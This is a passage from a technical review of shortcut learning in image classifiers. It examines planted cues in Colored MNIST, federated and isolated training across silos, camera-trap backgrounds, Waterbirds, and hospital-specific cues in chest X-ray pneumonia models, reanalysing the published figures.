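The fall makes sense if a network keeps the shape and discards much of the rest of the picture. There are only ten shapes, so identifying one takes at most 3.3 bits, far less than describing a photograph.

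### Colour as the planted cue

Colored MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, allows a stricter test than removing the cue, because the cue can point to the wrong answer at test time. Arjovsky and colleagues built it from MNIST, a standard collection of grey handwritten digits, in four steps:

1. Give each picture a provisional label of 0 if the digit is 0 to 4, and 1 if it is 5 to 9.
2. Reverse this label with a probability of 25% to obtain the final label.
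3. Copy the final label to a colour code, and reverse the code with a probability that depends on the environment.
4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

The probability in step 3 is 20% in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

| Environment | Digit points to the final label | Colour points to the final label |
|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 75% | 80% |
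| Training 2 | 75% | 90% |
| Test | 75% | 10% |

Step 2 makes the digit less reliable than the colour, so the best classifier for either training environment follows the colour whenever the two disagree, just as Alice's model follows the background. That classifier would be right only 10% of the time in the test environment, compared with 75% for one that used only the digit.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* reduces Colored MNIST to two bits, one for the digit group and one for the colour. It describes each environment by how often the digit and the colour, in that order, mispredict the label. The training environments are (0.25, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.1). In this notation, Alice's silo is (0.15, 0.05) and Bob's is (0.15, 1 − q). The paper also considers environments of (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.25), where the digit predicts the label better, so the best classifier follows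 the digit when the two disagree. Whether the best classifier follows colour therefore depends on how much noise the researchers add to the labels.

The original experiment pooled both training environments, so it did not test isolated training. Researchers could adapt it to test silos by giving each environment to a different client.

*Clustered Federated Learning via Embedding Distributions* (2025) divides coloured digits among clients and uses a cue that is hard to see. One group of clients has uniformly green digits, a second has green digits whose brightness varies slightly with the digit, and a third has uniformly purple digits. The experiment tests whether a method can automatically separate clients with the planted cue from the others, which is difficult because the two green groups look almost the same. The design would also suit a test of isolated training, because the uniformly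 green clients provide a comparison for the clients with the brightness cue. The experiment with shapes lacked a similar comparison.

### A different cue in every silo

Xu, Lin and Wang (2023), in *Bias-Eliminating Augmentation Learning for Debiased Federated Learning*, planted cues in all the silos and reported results for isolated training. Their motivating example is a group of pet owners who train a model to tell cats from dogs. One owner might have only orange cats and black dogs, so fur colour would predict the animal in that owner's pictures but not across the whole group's.

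The researchers divided each of three datasets among ten clients and linked the cue to the label differently for each client. In the combined training data, the cue had the same relation to the label as in the test data.

- **Colored MNIST.** The cue is the colour of the digit. This version keeps the ten digits as separate classes.
- **Corrupted CIFAR-10.** The cue is a type of damage to the picture, such as noise or blur.
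- **Collage CIFAR-10.** Each image combines four pictures. One is a CIFAR-10 photograph, which determines the label. The other three, a handwritten digit, an item of clothing and a house number, serve as cues.

In each silo, 99% or 99.9% of the pictures followed the local link. The table gives percentage accuracy on the unbiased test data. The isolated score is the average over the ten local models. FedBEAL is Xu and colleagues' method, which builds on FedAvg.

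| Dataset | Pictures that follow the local link | Isolated | FedAvg | FedBEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 99% | 46.90 | 93.90 | 98.58 |
| Colored MNIST | 99.9% | 14.46 | 72.67 | 91.99 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 99% | 16.80 | 49.03 | 59.18 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 99.9% | 13.19 | 40.28 | 49.09 |
| Collage CIFAR-10 | 99% | 12.28 | 52.93 | 69.53 |
| Collage CIFAR-10 | 99.9% | 10.58 | 36.91 | 64.53 |

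With ten classes, guessing would give about 10%, so most of the isolated models did little better than guessing. The result is much worse than in the experiment with shapes. One likely reason is that these test pictures still contain the cue, which often points to the wrong class. Tang and colleagues' test pictures did not contain the cue, so the models could use the object instead.

FedAvg draws on ten times as much data as isolated training, so the cue alone does not explain the gap between them. The two Colored MNIST scores for isolated training are a better comparison because silo size was the same in both versions. If the clients had equal shares of the 60,000 training pictures, each had 6,000, of which about 60 contradicted the cue in one version and about 6 in the other. Accuracy fell from 46.90% in the first version to 14.46% in the second, and this 32-point drop is strong evidence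 that the models relied on colour. On the other two datasets, the isolated models were already close to chance at 99%, so their accuracy could not fall much further.

FedBEAL makes use of the difference between local and shared models. Each client trains a second network that blends two of its pictures, xᵢ and xⱼ, which have different labels:

x̃ = M · xᵢ + (1 − M) · xⱼ.

The mask M determines how much of each picture to use at every point. The blended picture, x̃, keeps the label of xᵢ. Training pushes the shared model to give x̃ the same prediction as xᵢ, and the client's previous local model to give it the same prediction as xⱼ. If the shared model relies more on the object and the local model more on the cue, x̃ should combine the object from xᵢ with the cue from xⱼ. In Colored MNIST, for example, the blended pictures kept the shape of one digit and took the colour of the other. The client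 then trains on these pictures as extra exceptions to the cue. A client that trains in isolation cannot use this method, because it has no shared model.

FedBEAL's main advantage is that it doesn't require knowing the type of cue beforehand. Simpler ways of mixing pictures worked as well or better when they suited the cue. MixStyle, which transfers the style of one picture to another, reached 99.20% on the harder version of Colored MNIST but only 34.09% on the harder Collage data. CutMix, which pastes a region of one picture into another, reached 63.98% on the same Collage data but only 59.55% on Colored MNIST.

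Several methods designed for other differences between silos did not help much. On the harder Collage data, FedProx, SCAFFOLD and MOON, which are meant to keep local training consistent with the shared model, all scored below FedAvg, at between 19.97% and 33.85%. A method that handles label skew may therefore not help with a planted cue.

To check that local models are more biased than the shared one, Xu and colleagues define a model's bias level as

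S = 1 − (accuracy on unbiased test data) / (accuracy on the client's biased data).

On Colored MNIST, S was higher for the local models than for the shared one. But any fall in accuracy raises S. Calculated from Tang and colleagues' averages, S is 0.70 for the clients with shapes and 0.59 for the clean clients, which had no planted cue. S is therefore informative about a cue only when the models being compared differ in little else.

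### Watermarks that identify the client

Ling, Shi and colleagues (2024) studied watermarks as a cue in *Federated Morozov Regularization for Shortcut Learning in Privacy Preserving Learning*. Data owners can add a visible logo or a hidden pattern to their pictures to prove ownership, and Ling and colleagues argue that a model may learn to rely on these marks.

A model trained on a single silo cannot use a watermark as a shortcut if it appears on every picture in that silo. A model trained on several silos can, because the watermark can identify which silo a picture came from, much as a mark on a scan can identify the hospital. This shortcut requires both watermarks that differ between silos and label skew, meaning that the mix of labels also differs between silos.

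The study used 40 small computers as clients and trained only federated models, so it has no baseline for isolated training. Ling and colleagues added watermarks to MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. They also used COVID-FL, a set of medical images that already had different watermarks from the institutions that collected them. After training on watermarked data, FedAvg did better on clean test pictures than on watermarked ones in every case:

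| Dataset | Clean test pictures (%) | Watermarked test pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.35 | 92.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 71.29 | 64.07 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 25.56 | 15.45 |
| COVID-FL | 77.30 | 74.43 |

Removing the watermarks raised the model's accuracy, but it should have lowered it if the watermarks were helping the model as a shortcut. The simplest explanation is that watermarks make pictures harder to recognise. The model could still have learned a shortcut if the watermarks on the test pictures were linked to different classes than in training, since they would then mislead it.

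Ling and colleagues also varied the watermarks and the class mixes separately, using a Dirichlet parameter for each, so we can check whether varied watermarks do more harm when clients have different mixes of classes. We would expect this if the model is using the watermarks to recognise clients. The scores below are for Fed-FD, a comparison method that randomly filters out some of an image's frequencies.

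| Dataset | Class mixes | No watermarks | Similar watermarks | Varied watermarks | Points lost when similar watermarks become varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Nearly equal | 85.13 | 83.86 | 72.01 | 11.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | Skewed | 75.63 | 69.07 | 68.04 | 1.03 |
| MNIST | Nearly equal | 98.64 | 97.85 | 96.54 | 1.31 |
| MNIST | Skewed | 97.20 | 96.24 | 93.83 | 2.41 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Nearly equal | 39.73 | 36.59 | 28.12 | 8.47 |
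| Tiny-ImageNet | Skewed | 36.80 | 33.74 | 24.03 | 9.71 |

On CIFAR-10, varied watermarks did far more harm when the clients' class mixes were nearly equal, even though recognising the client would then barely help a model predict the label. On MNIST and Tiny-ImageNet, label skew increased the harm by only about one point. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from something other than models using the client's identity to predict the label, such as the difficulty of learning from pictures that clients have altered in different ways.

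Ling and colleagues' method estimates the position and strength of each client's watermarks, combines the estimates on the server, and uses them to decide how strongly to penalise large weights in each client's model. With skewed classes and varied watermarks, it scored 79.26% on watermarked CIFAR-10 pictures, 11.22 points more than Fed-FD. We can't tell from this improvement whether the watermarks had acted as shortcuts, because a method that copes better with obscured pictures would also score higher. Swapping watermarks between clients' test pictures would be more informative, because a model that uses watermarks to recognise clients should then shift its predictions towards the classes common in the silo where the new watermark came from.

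## How strongly do backgrounds and camera locations mislead models?

Camera traps are cameras that biologists leave in the wild to take pictures whenever they sense heat or movement. Each one photographs the same scene for months, so its pictures form a natural silo with its own background, lighting and mix of species.

A model trained on one such camera could use things that change in the scene as cues, but not the constant background. If bobcats came mostly at night and birds by day, the model could use the grey of infrared pictures to identify bobcats. With several cameras, the background also becomes a cue whenever the mix of species differs between them, much as a mark on a scan can reveal which hospital it came from.

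### Familiar and new camera locations

Beery and colleagues used 57,868 pictures covering 15 classes of animal, taken by 20 cameras picked at random from a collection in the American Southwest. They trained a network on 13,553 pictures pooled from ten of the cameras, then tested it on pictures the same ten took on other days and on pictures from nine new cameras. All 20 cameras were in one region, so the species stayed much the same while the scenes changed.

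The table gives the percentage of wrong answers. In the last two rows, a burst of pictures counts as correct if the network classifies at least one picture in it correctly.

| Input | Familiar cameras | New cameras | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1 | 41.0 | 22.0 |
| Animal cropped out | 8.1 | 19.6 | 11.4 |
| Whole picture, best of burst | 14.9 | 28.7 | 13.8 |
| Animal cropped out, best of burst | 5.5 | 12.1 | 6.5 |

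The error on whole pictures more than doubled at new cameras. Cropping to the animal removed only about half of that rise, which suggests that the background around the animal was not the only cause. The crops still contained some background, and the cameras also differed in angle, lighting and type of flash.

Even the half that disappeared may not all be due to the background. Cropping also cut the error from 19.1% to 8.1% at familiar cameras, where a background shortcut should help. This is probably because the animal fills more of a cropped picture, which makes it easier to recognise at any camera.

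Beery and colleagues also suspected that training on empty pictures made the network learn the backgrounds. They retrained it without these pictures, but the error at new cameras barely changed, from 41.08% to 41.04%.

The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so Beery and colleagues consider a change in class frequencies an unlikely explanation for the gap. The models may still have used the camera's identity as a shortcut, because each camera had its own mix of species. Ye and colleagues estimate that unfamiliar inputs make up most of the difference between these locations, which points to another cause. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) therefore overstates the result when it credits Beery and colleagues with showing that the gap arises largely because models exploit repeated backgrounds.

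Training on more images of a class helped, but slowly. Beery and colleagues estimated that reaching the same error took about 500 training examples of a class when testing at familiar cameras and 10,000 when testing at new ones. These figures are rough because they come from lines that fitted the individual classes poorly (an average r² of 0.26).

Detecting animals transferred better to new cameras than identifying their species. Beery and colleagues trained two detectors, which draw a box around each animal, and scored them by mean average precision, where 100 is perfect. One detector scored 77.1 at familiar cameras and 70.2 at new ones. Using its most confident detection in each burst of images raised those scores to 84.8 and 84.1.

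### iWildCam and more recent work

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *WILDS*, a collection of tests for models in changed conditions. Their iWildCam test has 203,029 pictures from 323 cameras in several countries, and 182 classes, one of which is "empty". They trained a network on pooled pictures from 243 cameras, then tested it on pictures taken by the same cameras on other days and by 48 new cameras.

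Their main score is macro F1. For each species, let TP be the number of pictures the model correctly assigns to it, FP the number it wrongly assigns to it, and FN the number it misses. The species' score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

and macro F1 is the average over species, so a rare animal counts as much as a common one.

Koh and colleagues used two sets of new cameras, one for choosing training settings and one for the final test, each with a matching set of pictures from familiar cameras.

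| Pictures | Macro F1, familiar | Macro F1, new | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For choosing settings | 48.8 | 37.4 | 82.5 | 62.7 |
| For the final test | 47.0 | 31.0 | 75.7 | 71.6 |

In the final test, macro F1 fell by 16 points but accuracy by only 4. In the other comparison, accuracy fell by 20 points. The size of the fall therefore depends heavily on which score is used and which cameras are new. Koh and colleagues attribute part of the variation in accuracy to how many empty pictures each camera took, and part of the variation in macro F1 to which species appear in each set.

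The researchers removed test pictures of any class missing from training, so missing classes can't explain the fall. They suggest that the network had linked particular species to particular places, but they did not test this by changing the backgrounds.

Using camera labels in training did not solve the problem. Invariant risk minimization, with each camera as an environment, reduced macro F1 at the new cameras from 31.0 to 15.1. Koh and colleagues suspect that its penalty is hard to estimate for cameras with few pictures. CORAL, which penalises differences between cameras in the averages and correlations of a network's features, scored 32.8.

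New locations were still a problem in 2026. *Standing on Open Shoulders* calls them a persistent difficulty and describes an evaluation in which camera-trap software had low to moderate success at finding each species in users' own data. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) presents a model for 31 classes found in the United Kingdom. It warns that such models "tend to learn the cameras as much as the animals", and that the model's strong scores do not show that it would work at a new site.

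Current systems try to reduce the problem by using a general detector, such as MegaDetector, to find the animals and discard empty pictures, then a regional model to identify the species. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) reports that classifying the cropped animal is more accurate than classifying the whole picture, as Beery and colleagues also found. But in Beery and colleagues' study, the error on crops was still more than twice as high at new cameras as at familiar ones, so a good detector alone does not solve the problem.

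### Waterbirds

Waterbirds, one of the datasets Puli and colleagues used to test margin control, uses composite pictures to isolate the effect of the background. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs using the outlines supplied with the photographs, then pasted each bird onto a picture of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from all other birds.

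In training, 95% of each class has the matching background:

| Group | Training pictures |
|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 |
| Landbird on water | 184 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 |

The cue agreement is therefore 95%, as in Alice's silo. In the test set, half the birds of each class are on land and half on water, so a model that used only the background would be right 50% of the time. The cue agreement is also 50% in the pool of Alice's and Bob's pictures when q = 5%.

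Sagawa and colleagues took a network pretrained on other images and trained it in the ordinary way. Its average accuracy, weighted to match the mix of groups in the training data, was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst group was only 60.0%. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) reports almost the same scores, 97.3% and 63.2%, and identifies the worst group as waterbirds on land.

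If waterbirds on land were also the worst group in the first experiment, the average accuracy implies that the network correctly classified between 97.6% and 99.3% of birds with matching backgrounds. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training mix, so their errors hardly affect the average. The two published figures imply only that accuracy for landbirds on water was at least 60%.

How long the network trains, and how strongly a penalty keeps its weights small, make a large difference. These are Sagawa and colleagues' results for ordinary training:

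| Training | Worst group, training pictures (%) | Worst group, test pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 passes through the data | 100.0 | 60.0 |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 35.7 | 21.3 |
| One pass | 7.1 | 6.7 |

After one pass through the training data, the network almost always classified images by the background when the bird and background conflicted. After long training, it classified all 56 training images of waterbirds on land correctly but misclassified 40% of new ones. It had evidently memorised some of the exceptions, as Puli and colleagues' linear model did.

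A silo might not contain any pictures of birds on mismatched backgrounds. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) trained networks with and without the 240 mismatched pictures. With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy was 74.9% when they were included and 33.4% when they were left out. A model that used only the background would score 0%, so the network trained without them had still learned something about the birds, even though the background always gave the right answer during training.

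Group DRO, a method that trains on whichever group currently has the highest error, raised worst-group accuracy to 82.2% when the exceptions were present. But it can't give more weight to examples that a silo doesn't have, and without the exceptions it scored 27.6%, slightly worse than ordinary training.

*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) reports accuracy for all four groups, which shows how the background affects each one. Its model classifies pictures by recognisable concepts, so the figures do not describe ordinary training. The researchers tested the model on 1,000 pictures in three versions: complete, with the background blanked out, and with the bird blanked out.

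| Version | Matching backgrounds, two groups (%) | Conflicting backgrounds, two groups (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 97.6 and 98.2 | 70.5 and 77.0 |
| Bird only | 88.7 and 89.3 | 78.1 and 84.1 |
| Background only | 90.6 and 97.3 | 30.3 and 34.5 |

Removing the background lowered accuracy where it matched the bird and raised accuracy where it conflicted, as expected of a model that uses both. The researchers probably didn't separate the bird from the background perfectly, because they defined the "bird" as the parts of the picture that the model itself had kept.

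### What pasted backgrounds gain and lose

The main advantage of Waterbirds is that researchers choose the background behind each bird. They can put enough waterbirds on land in the test set to measure how well a model performs on that group, which has only 56 training examples. They can also change how strongly the background predicts the type of bird. *AIM* (2025), for example, uses both the usual dataset and a version in which the background matches the bird in every training image.

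Controlling the backgrounds makes the Waterbirds images less realistic. Pasted birds can have unnatural edges or lighting, and a real collection would have far more than two kinds of background. Researchers also chose to match bird and background in 95% of the training images, so the dataset can be used to test how a network responds to a strong cue, but not to measure how common such cues are in nature. Koh and colleagues warn more generally that models that handle artificial changes well may still fail on real ones.

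Some Waterbirds labels may also be wrong. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) sorts the same bird species into land and water, and lists the Eastern Towhee, Western Meadowlark and Western Wood Pewee as "water". All three are land birds, and another towhee is listed under "land". All three names contain "tern", so an automatic search for terns may have caused the mistake. If Waterbirds has the same errors, some correct answers count as wrong.

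### Recombining objects and backgrounds within each client

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Deconfounding and Debiasing Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use a similar kind of pasting to train models. In their method, FedDDL, each client does the following with its own pictures:

1. A pretrained detector, Grounding DINO, receives the name of the label and draws a box around the object.
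2. The client separates the contents of the box from the background.
3. It averages several backgrounds and pastes a rotated, flipped or resized object onto the result.
4. It trains on the original and the new pictures, keeping the object's label.

The two-silo example shows why this could work without anyone else's data. Suppose Alice pastes her birds and other animals equally often onto forest and shore. The background then agrees with the label in 50% of her new pictures and 95% of her originals. If both sets count equally, the background agrees with the label 72.5% of the time overall, below the 85% for shape, so the best classifier now follows the shape. The extra information comes from the detector, which identifies the part of the picture that matters.

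FedDDL's second component does involve the other clients. For each class, every client averages the shared model's features over its object-only pictures, and the server averages the results into one prototype. During training, each client pulls the features of its pictures towards the prototype of the correct class and pushes them away from the prototypes of other classes.

Qi and colleagues tested FedDDL on NICO-Animal and NICO-Vehicle, which each have ten classes photographed against various backgrounds. They trained on either the first or the last seven backgrounds of each class and tested on the rest. Seven clients exchanged models over 50 rounds. The table gives the accuracy of the shared model.

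| Dataset and training backgrounds | FedAvg | Best existing method | FedDDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, first seven | 44.38 | 48.49 | 53.37 |
| Animals, last seven | 52.75 | 57.31 | 62.59 |
| Vehicles, first seven | 63.28 | 70.14 | 73.38 |
| Vehicles, last seven | 59.05 | 62.23 | 66.20 |

The paper reports that FedDDL gains an average of 4.5 points over nine existing methods. This matches FedDDL's average lead over the best of the nine in each comparison, counting both the shared model and the clients' local models. Its lead over FedAvg is about twice as large. The local models also took part in the exchange, so their scores don't show how well models perform when trained in isolation.

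To see what each component contributed, the researchers added them to FedAvg separately:

| Added to FedAvg | Animals, last seven | Vehicles, last seven |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.75 | 59.05 |
| New pictures | 57.78 | 63.11 |
| Prototypes, applied to original pictures | 54.39 | 62.43 |
| Prototypes, applied to original and new pictures | 57.43 | 63.49 |
| Both components | 62.54 | 66.20 |

The new pictures alone added 5.0 points for animals and 4.1 for vehicles. They also improved MOON, another federated method, by 4.8 to 6.9 points. These gains fit the idea that backgrounds had caused errors, since the new pictures weaken the link between background and label. But the pictures also give the model more training examples, show objects at different sizes and angles, and add information from the detector about where the object is.

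A better comparison would paste each object onto other backgrounds from its own class. The model would get the same number of new pictures, equally altered, but the link between background and label would remain. Any further gain from mixing backgrounds across classes would then come from breaking that link.

Qi and colleagues offer more direct evidence in a few examples. When they masked the object, a FedAvg model still confidently predicted "dog" for grass and "cow" for a river. When training included the new pictures, the predictions were spread almost evenly across the classes. The examples show that FedAvg had linked these backgrounds to labels, but not how often the background outweighs a visible object or how many of the test errors it explains.

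### One location or several?

Of these experiments, Waterbirds is closest to isolated training, although it has no real silos.

| Study | Training data | Exchange between parties |
|---|---|---|
| Beery and colleagues | Ten cameras pooled | None |
| Koh and colleagues, iWildCam | 243 cameras pooled | None |
| Sagawa and colleagues, Waterbirds | One constructed dataset with two kinds of background | None |
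| Qi and colleagues | Seven clients with several backgrounds | Models and prototypes, every round |

If each camera is a silo, the two camera-trap experiments measure how well a model trained on pooled data works at a new silo. They can't show that a model trained on one camera would learn that camera's background, which is constant. They suggest that such a model would perform poorly on other cameras, since even a network trained on 243 cameras did not generalize well to new ones.

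A more basic problem with training on a single camera is that it may provide few pictures or few species. Half the cameras in iWildCam took fewer than about 200 pictures. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) lists cameras with far more, but 32 of them recorded only 7 to 17 classes each. A model trained on one of these cameras could not name any species missing from that camera's pictures.

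The experiments are more informative if a silo is everything one organisation holds. A wildlife agency with ten cameras has several backgrounds, each with its own mix of species, so its model could learn to use the backgrounds as cues even if the agency never shared data. Beery and colleagues' test at new cameras then resembles a test on another agency's pictures from the same region.

FedDDL's results are weaker evidence about isolated training, because its clients exchanged information in every round. The pasting step doesn't need this exchange, so researchers could test it on clients that train alone. The section "Does training across all silos remove the shortcut?" covers federated training results on Waterbirds.

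### When the background is useful evidence

Many species keep to one habitat, so the background can help identify an animal that is distant, blurred or half hidden. In the two-silo example, using the background raised accuracy on the pool when the background predicted the label correctly for 90% of Bob's pictures.

In the experiment with blanked-out backgrounds, the background raised the model's accuracy by about 9 points where it matched the bird and lowered it by about 7 where it conflicted. As a rough estimate, the model would therefore gain about 8 points from the background if background and bird matched in 95% of images, and lose about 6.5 if they matched in 5%. It would break even at about 45%. The true benefit may be smaller, because the unfamiliarity of birds on blank backgrounds may have lowered the model's accuracy on those images.

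A model may lose little average accuracy by relying less on the background if the object is clear enough. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after one pass through the data, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 6.7% to 86.0%. Average accuracy on the training mix, where the background matched the label 95% of the time, fell only from 93.8% to 93.2%.

A fixed camera's background can also help a model without being linked to a species. Some programs compare each picture with the usual empty scene to find what has changed. Koh and colleagues describe a method that stores information from each camera's earlier pictures and uses it to classify new ones. Such a model can use what is normal at a new camera instead of relying on links between backgrounds and species learned elsewhere, which may not hold there.

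Habitat is least reliable as evidence when an animal appears somewhere unusual. A model that relies on habitat may do well in routine counts but miss a species that has moved into new territory, which may be what the biologists set up the cameras to find.

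## What happens when a hospital trains alone?

Some hospital studies come closer to isolated training than the camera-trap experiments, because they train a model on a single hospital's images.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested how well models trained at one hospital worked at others. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems with very different rates of pneumonia.

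| Hospital system | X-rays | Patients | Average age | X-rays labelled as pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Clinical Center | 112,120 | 30,805 | 46.9 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 12,904 | 63.2 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 3,683 | 49.6 | 1.0% |

The patients differed. Most of Mount Sinai's images came from portable machines, which staff take to inpatients too unstable to visit the radiology department, while all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. The labelling differed too. People read the radiologists' reports to label Indiana's images, while computer programs processed the reports for the other two hospitals. Mount Sinai's program counted an image as positive for pneumonia even if the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

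### Scores at home and elsewhere

The researchers trained the same type of network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images, and on both together. They set aside a fifth of the patients at these two hospitals for testing and used all of Indiana's images as an external test. The table gives the AUC for pneumonia. The last row is for a rule that ignores the image and scores each patient by the pneumonia rate at their hospital.

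| Trained on | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Indiana test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |
| Hospital-only rule | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.861 |

Both isolated models did significantly worse at the other large hospital than at their own. AUC fell by 0.055 for the NIH model and by 0.085 for the Mount Sinai model. Neither did significantly worse at Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the NIH model's AUC there ran from 0.644 to 0.807, so the test could have missed a fall as large as that model's fall at Mount Sinai.

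On the same Mount Sinai test images, the NIH model scored 0.107 below Mount Sinai's own model. On the NIH test images, the Mount Sinai model scored only 0.033 below NIH's own model, which itself reached just 0.750. More than half of the Mount Sinai model's drop at NIH may therefore be due to a harder test, perhaps because of NIH's patients or labels. The NIH model had the larger gap even though NIH had more than twice as many images.

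AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it doesn't show whether the predicted risks are realistic. Zech and colleagues also calculated calibration slopes, which equal 1 when predicted risks rise in step with actual ones. The slope was 0.047 for the Mount Sinai model at NIH and 10.4 for the NIH model at Mount Sinai. The predicted risks would have badly misled a hospital that acted on them directly. The difference in pneumonia rates could produce such errors without any shortcut.

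### Why the pooled scores are higher

The Mount Sinai model scored 0.862 on the pooled test, more than it scored at either hospital. This is possible because a pooled AUC is not an average of the hospitals' AUCs. It compares every image that shows pneumonia with every image that does not, including images from different hospitals. The pneumonia rates and the sizes of the test sets imply roughly how common each comparison is:

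| Image with pneumonia | Image without pneumonia | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.0% |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.5% |
| NIH | NIH | 6.8% |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.7% |

The hospital-only rule always ranks Mount Sinai patients higher. It gets every comparison in the top row right, gets every comparison in the bottom row wrong, and guesses when both patients come from the same hospital. Its AUC should therefore be about

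0.730 + ½ × (0.185 + 0.068) ≈ 0.857,

which is close to the 0.861 that Zech and colleagues measured.

The same calculation helps to explain the joint model's score. Suppose that it ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and used signs of pneumonia only to order the images within each hospital. With its AUCs of 0.805 and 0.733 within the hospitals, it would score

0.730 + 0.185 × 0.805 + 0.068 × 0.733 ≈ 0.929.

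Its actual pooled score was 0.931. The match shows that the model could have reached this score without detecting pneumonia any better than it did within either hospital, but it does not prove that the model worked this way.

The isolated Mount Sinai model matched the hospital-only rule without seeing any NIH images, so it could not have learned that NIH patients were usually healthy. It may have given Mount Sinai's patients higher scores because they were sicker, or because portable X-rays look different.

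The pooled test also exaggerates what Mount Sinai would lose by training alone. The model trained only on Mount Sinai's data scored 0.069 below the joint model on the pooled test, but only 0.003 below it on Mount Sinai's test data and 0.016 below it on NIH's. The model trained only on NIH's data scored 0.110 below the joint model on Mount Sinai's test data but 0.017 above it on NIH's.

The joint model's AUC dropped from 0.931 on the pooled data to 0.815 at Indiana, which Zech and colleagues count as a failure to generalise. But 0.815 was still the highest score of the three models at Indiana, although the confidence intervals overlap. The drop is better evidence that the pooled score was inflated than that adding a second hospital did harm. "Does training across all silos remove the shortcut?" addresses the question of harm using a study of four datasets.

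### Changing the pneumonia rates on purpose

Zech and colleagues tested whether networks exploit a difference in pneumonia rates between hospitals. They built five training cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital. In every cohort, 5% of all patients had pneumonia, with equal rates for men and women. Only the split of cases between the hospitals differed from cohort to cohort. The AUC of the hospital-only rule in the table can be calculated from the pneumonia rates.

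| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Hospital-only rule, pooled | Network, pooled | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The networks scored higher on the pooled test when the hospital was a better predictor of pneumonia, regardless of which hospital had more cases. None of this gain carried over to Indiana. Because the cohorts were otherwise so similar, the experiment is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut.

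It is less clear that the shortcut made them worse at detecting pneumonia in Indiana. All four networks trained on unbalanced data scored lower there than the balanced one, but the confidence intervals are wide (0.552 to 0.730 for the lowest score and 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced network). Recognising NIH or Mount Sinai images doesn't help at Indiana, where every patient belongs to the same hospital system, but it could lower their scores if some Indiana images looked more like Mount Sinai's than others did.

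### Cues inside a single hospital

The cohort experiment trained networks on two hospitals' data, but Zech and colleagues found that departments within Mount Sinai also differed in their images and pneumonia rates.

They first trained a network to identify which hospital system an image came from. It was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. But cropping out the token would not have hidden the source, because in a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of about 36 of the 49 regions in each image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

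Another network learned to distinguish portable X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department. It classified all 6,254 test images correctly. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

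Pneumonia was also more common among the ward patients (41.1%) than among emergency department patients (32.8%). A model trained only at Mount Sinai could therefore have learned to use the department as a cue. Zech and colleagues did not test whether their pneumonia model did so.

The department was also a weak cue. About 93% of these portable images came from the wards, so a rule that ranked every ward patient above every emergency patient would have an AUC of about 0.51. The odds ratio between department and pneumonia was about 1.4, compared with 361 between background and label in Alice's silo. The department could explain very little of the Mount Sinai model's home score of 0.802. Other differences within the hospital may have mattered more. Zech and colleagues suggest that a model could learn to associate portable machines in general with pneumonia.

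### COVID-19 detectors

In 2020, many researchers reported very accurate detectors of COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They often took images of infected patients from one source and images of other patients from another, so a model could get the right answer by recognizing the source. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that in several of these studies the patients without COVID-19 were children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were on average over 40. A network could have separated the two groups by rib cage size.

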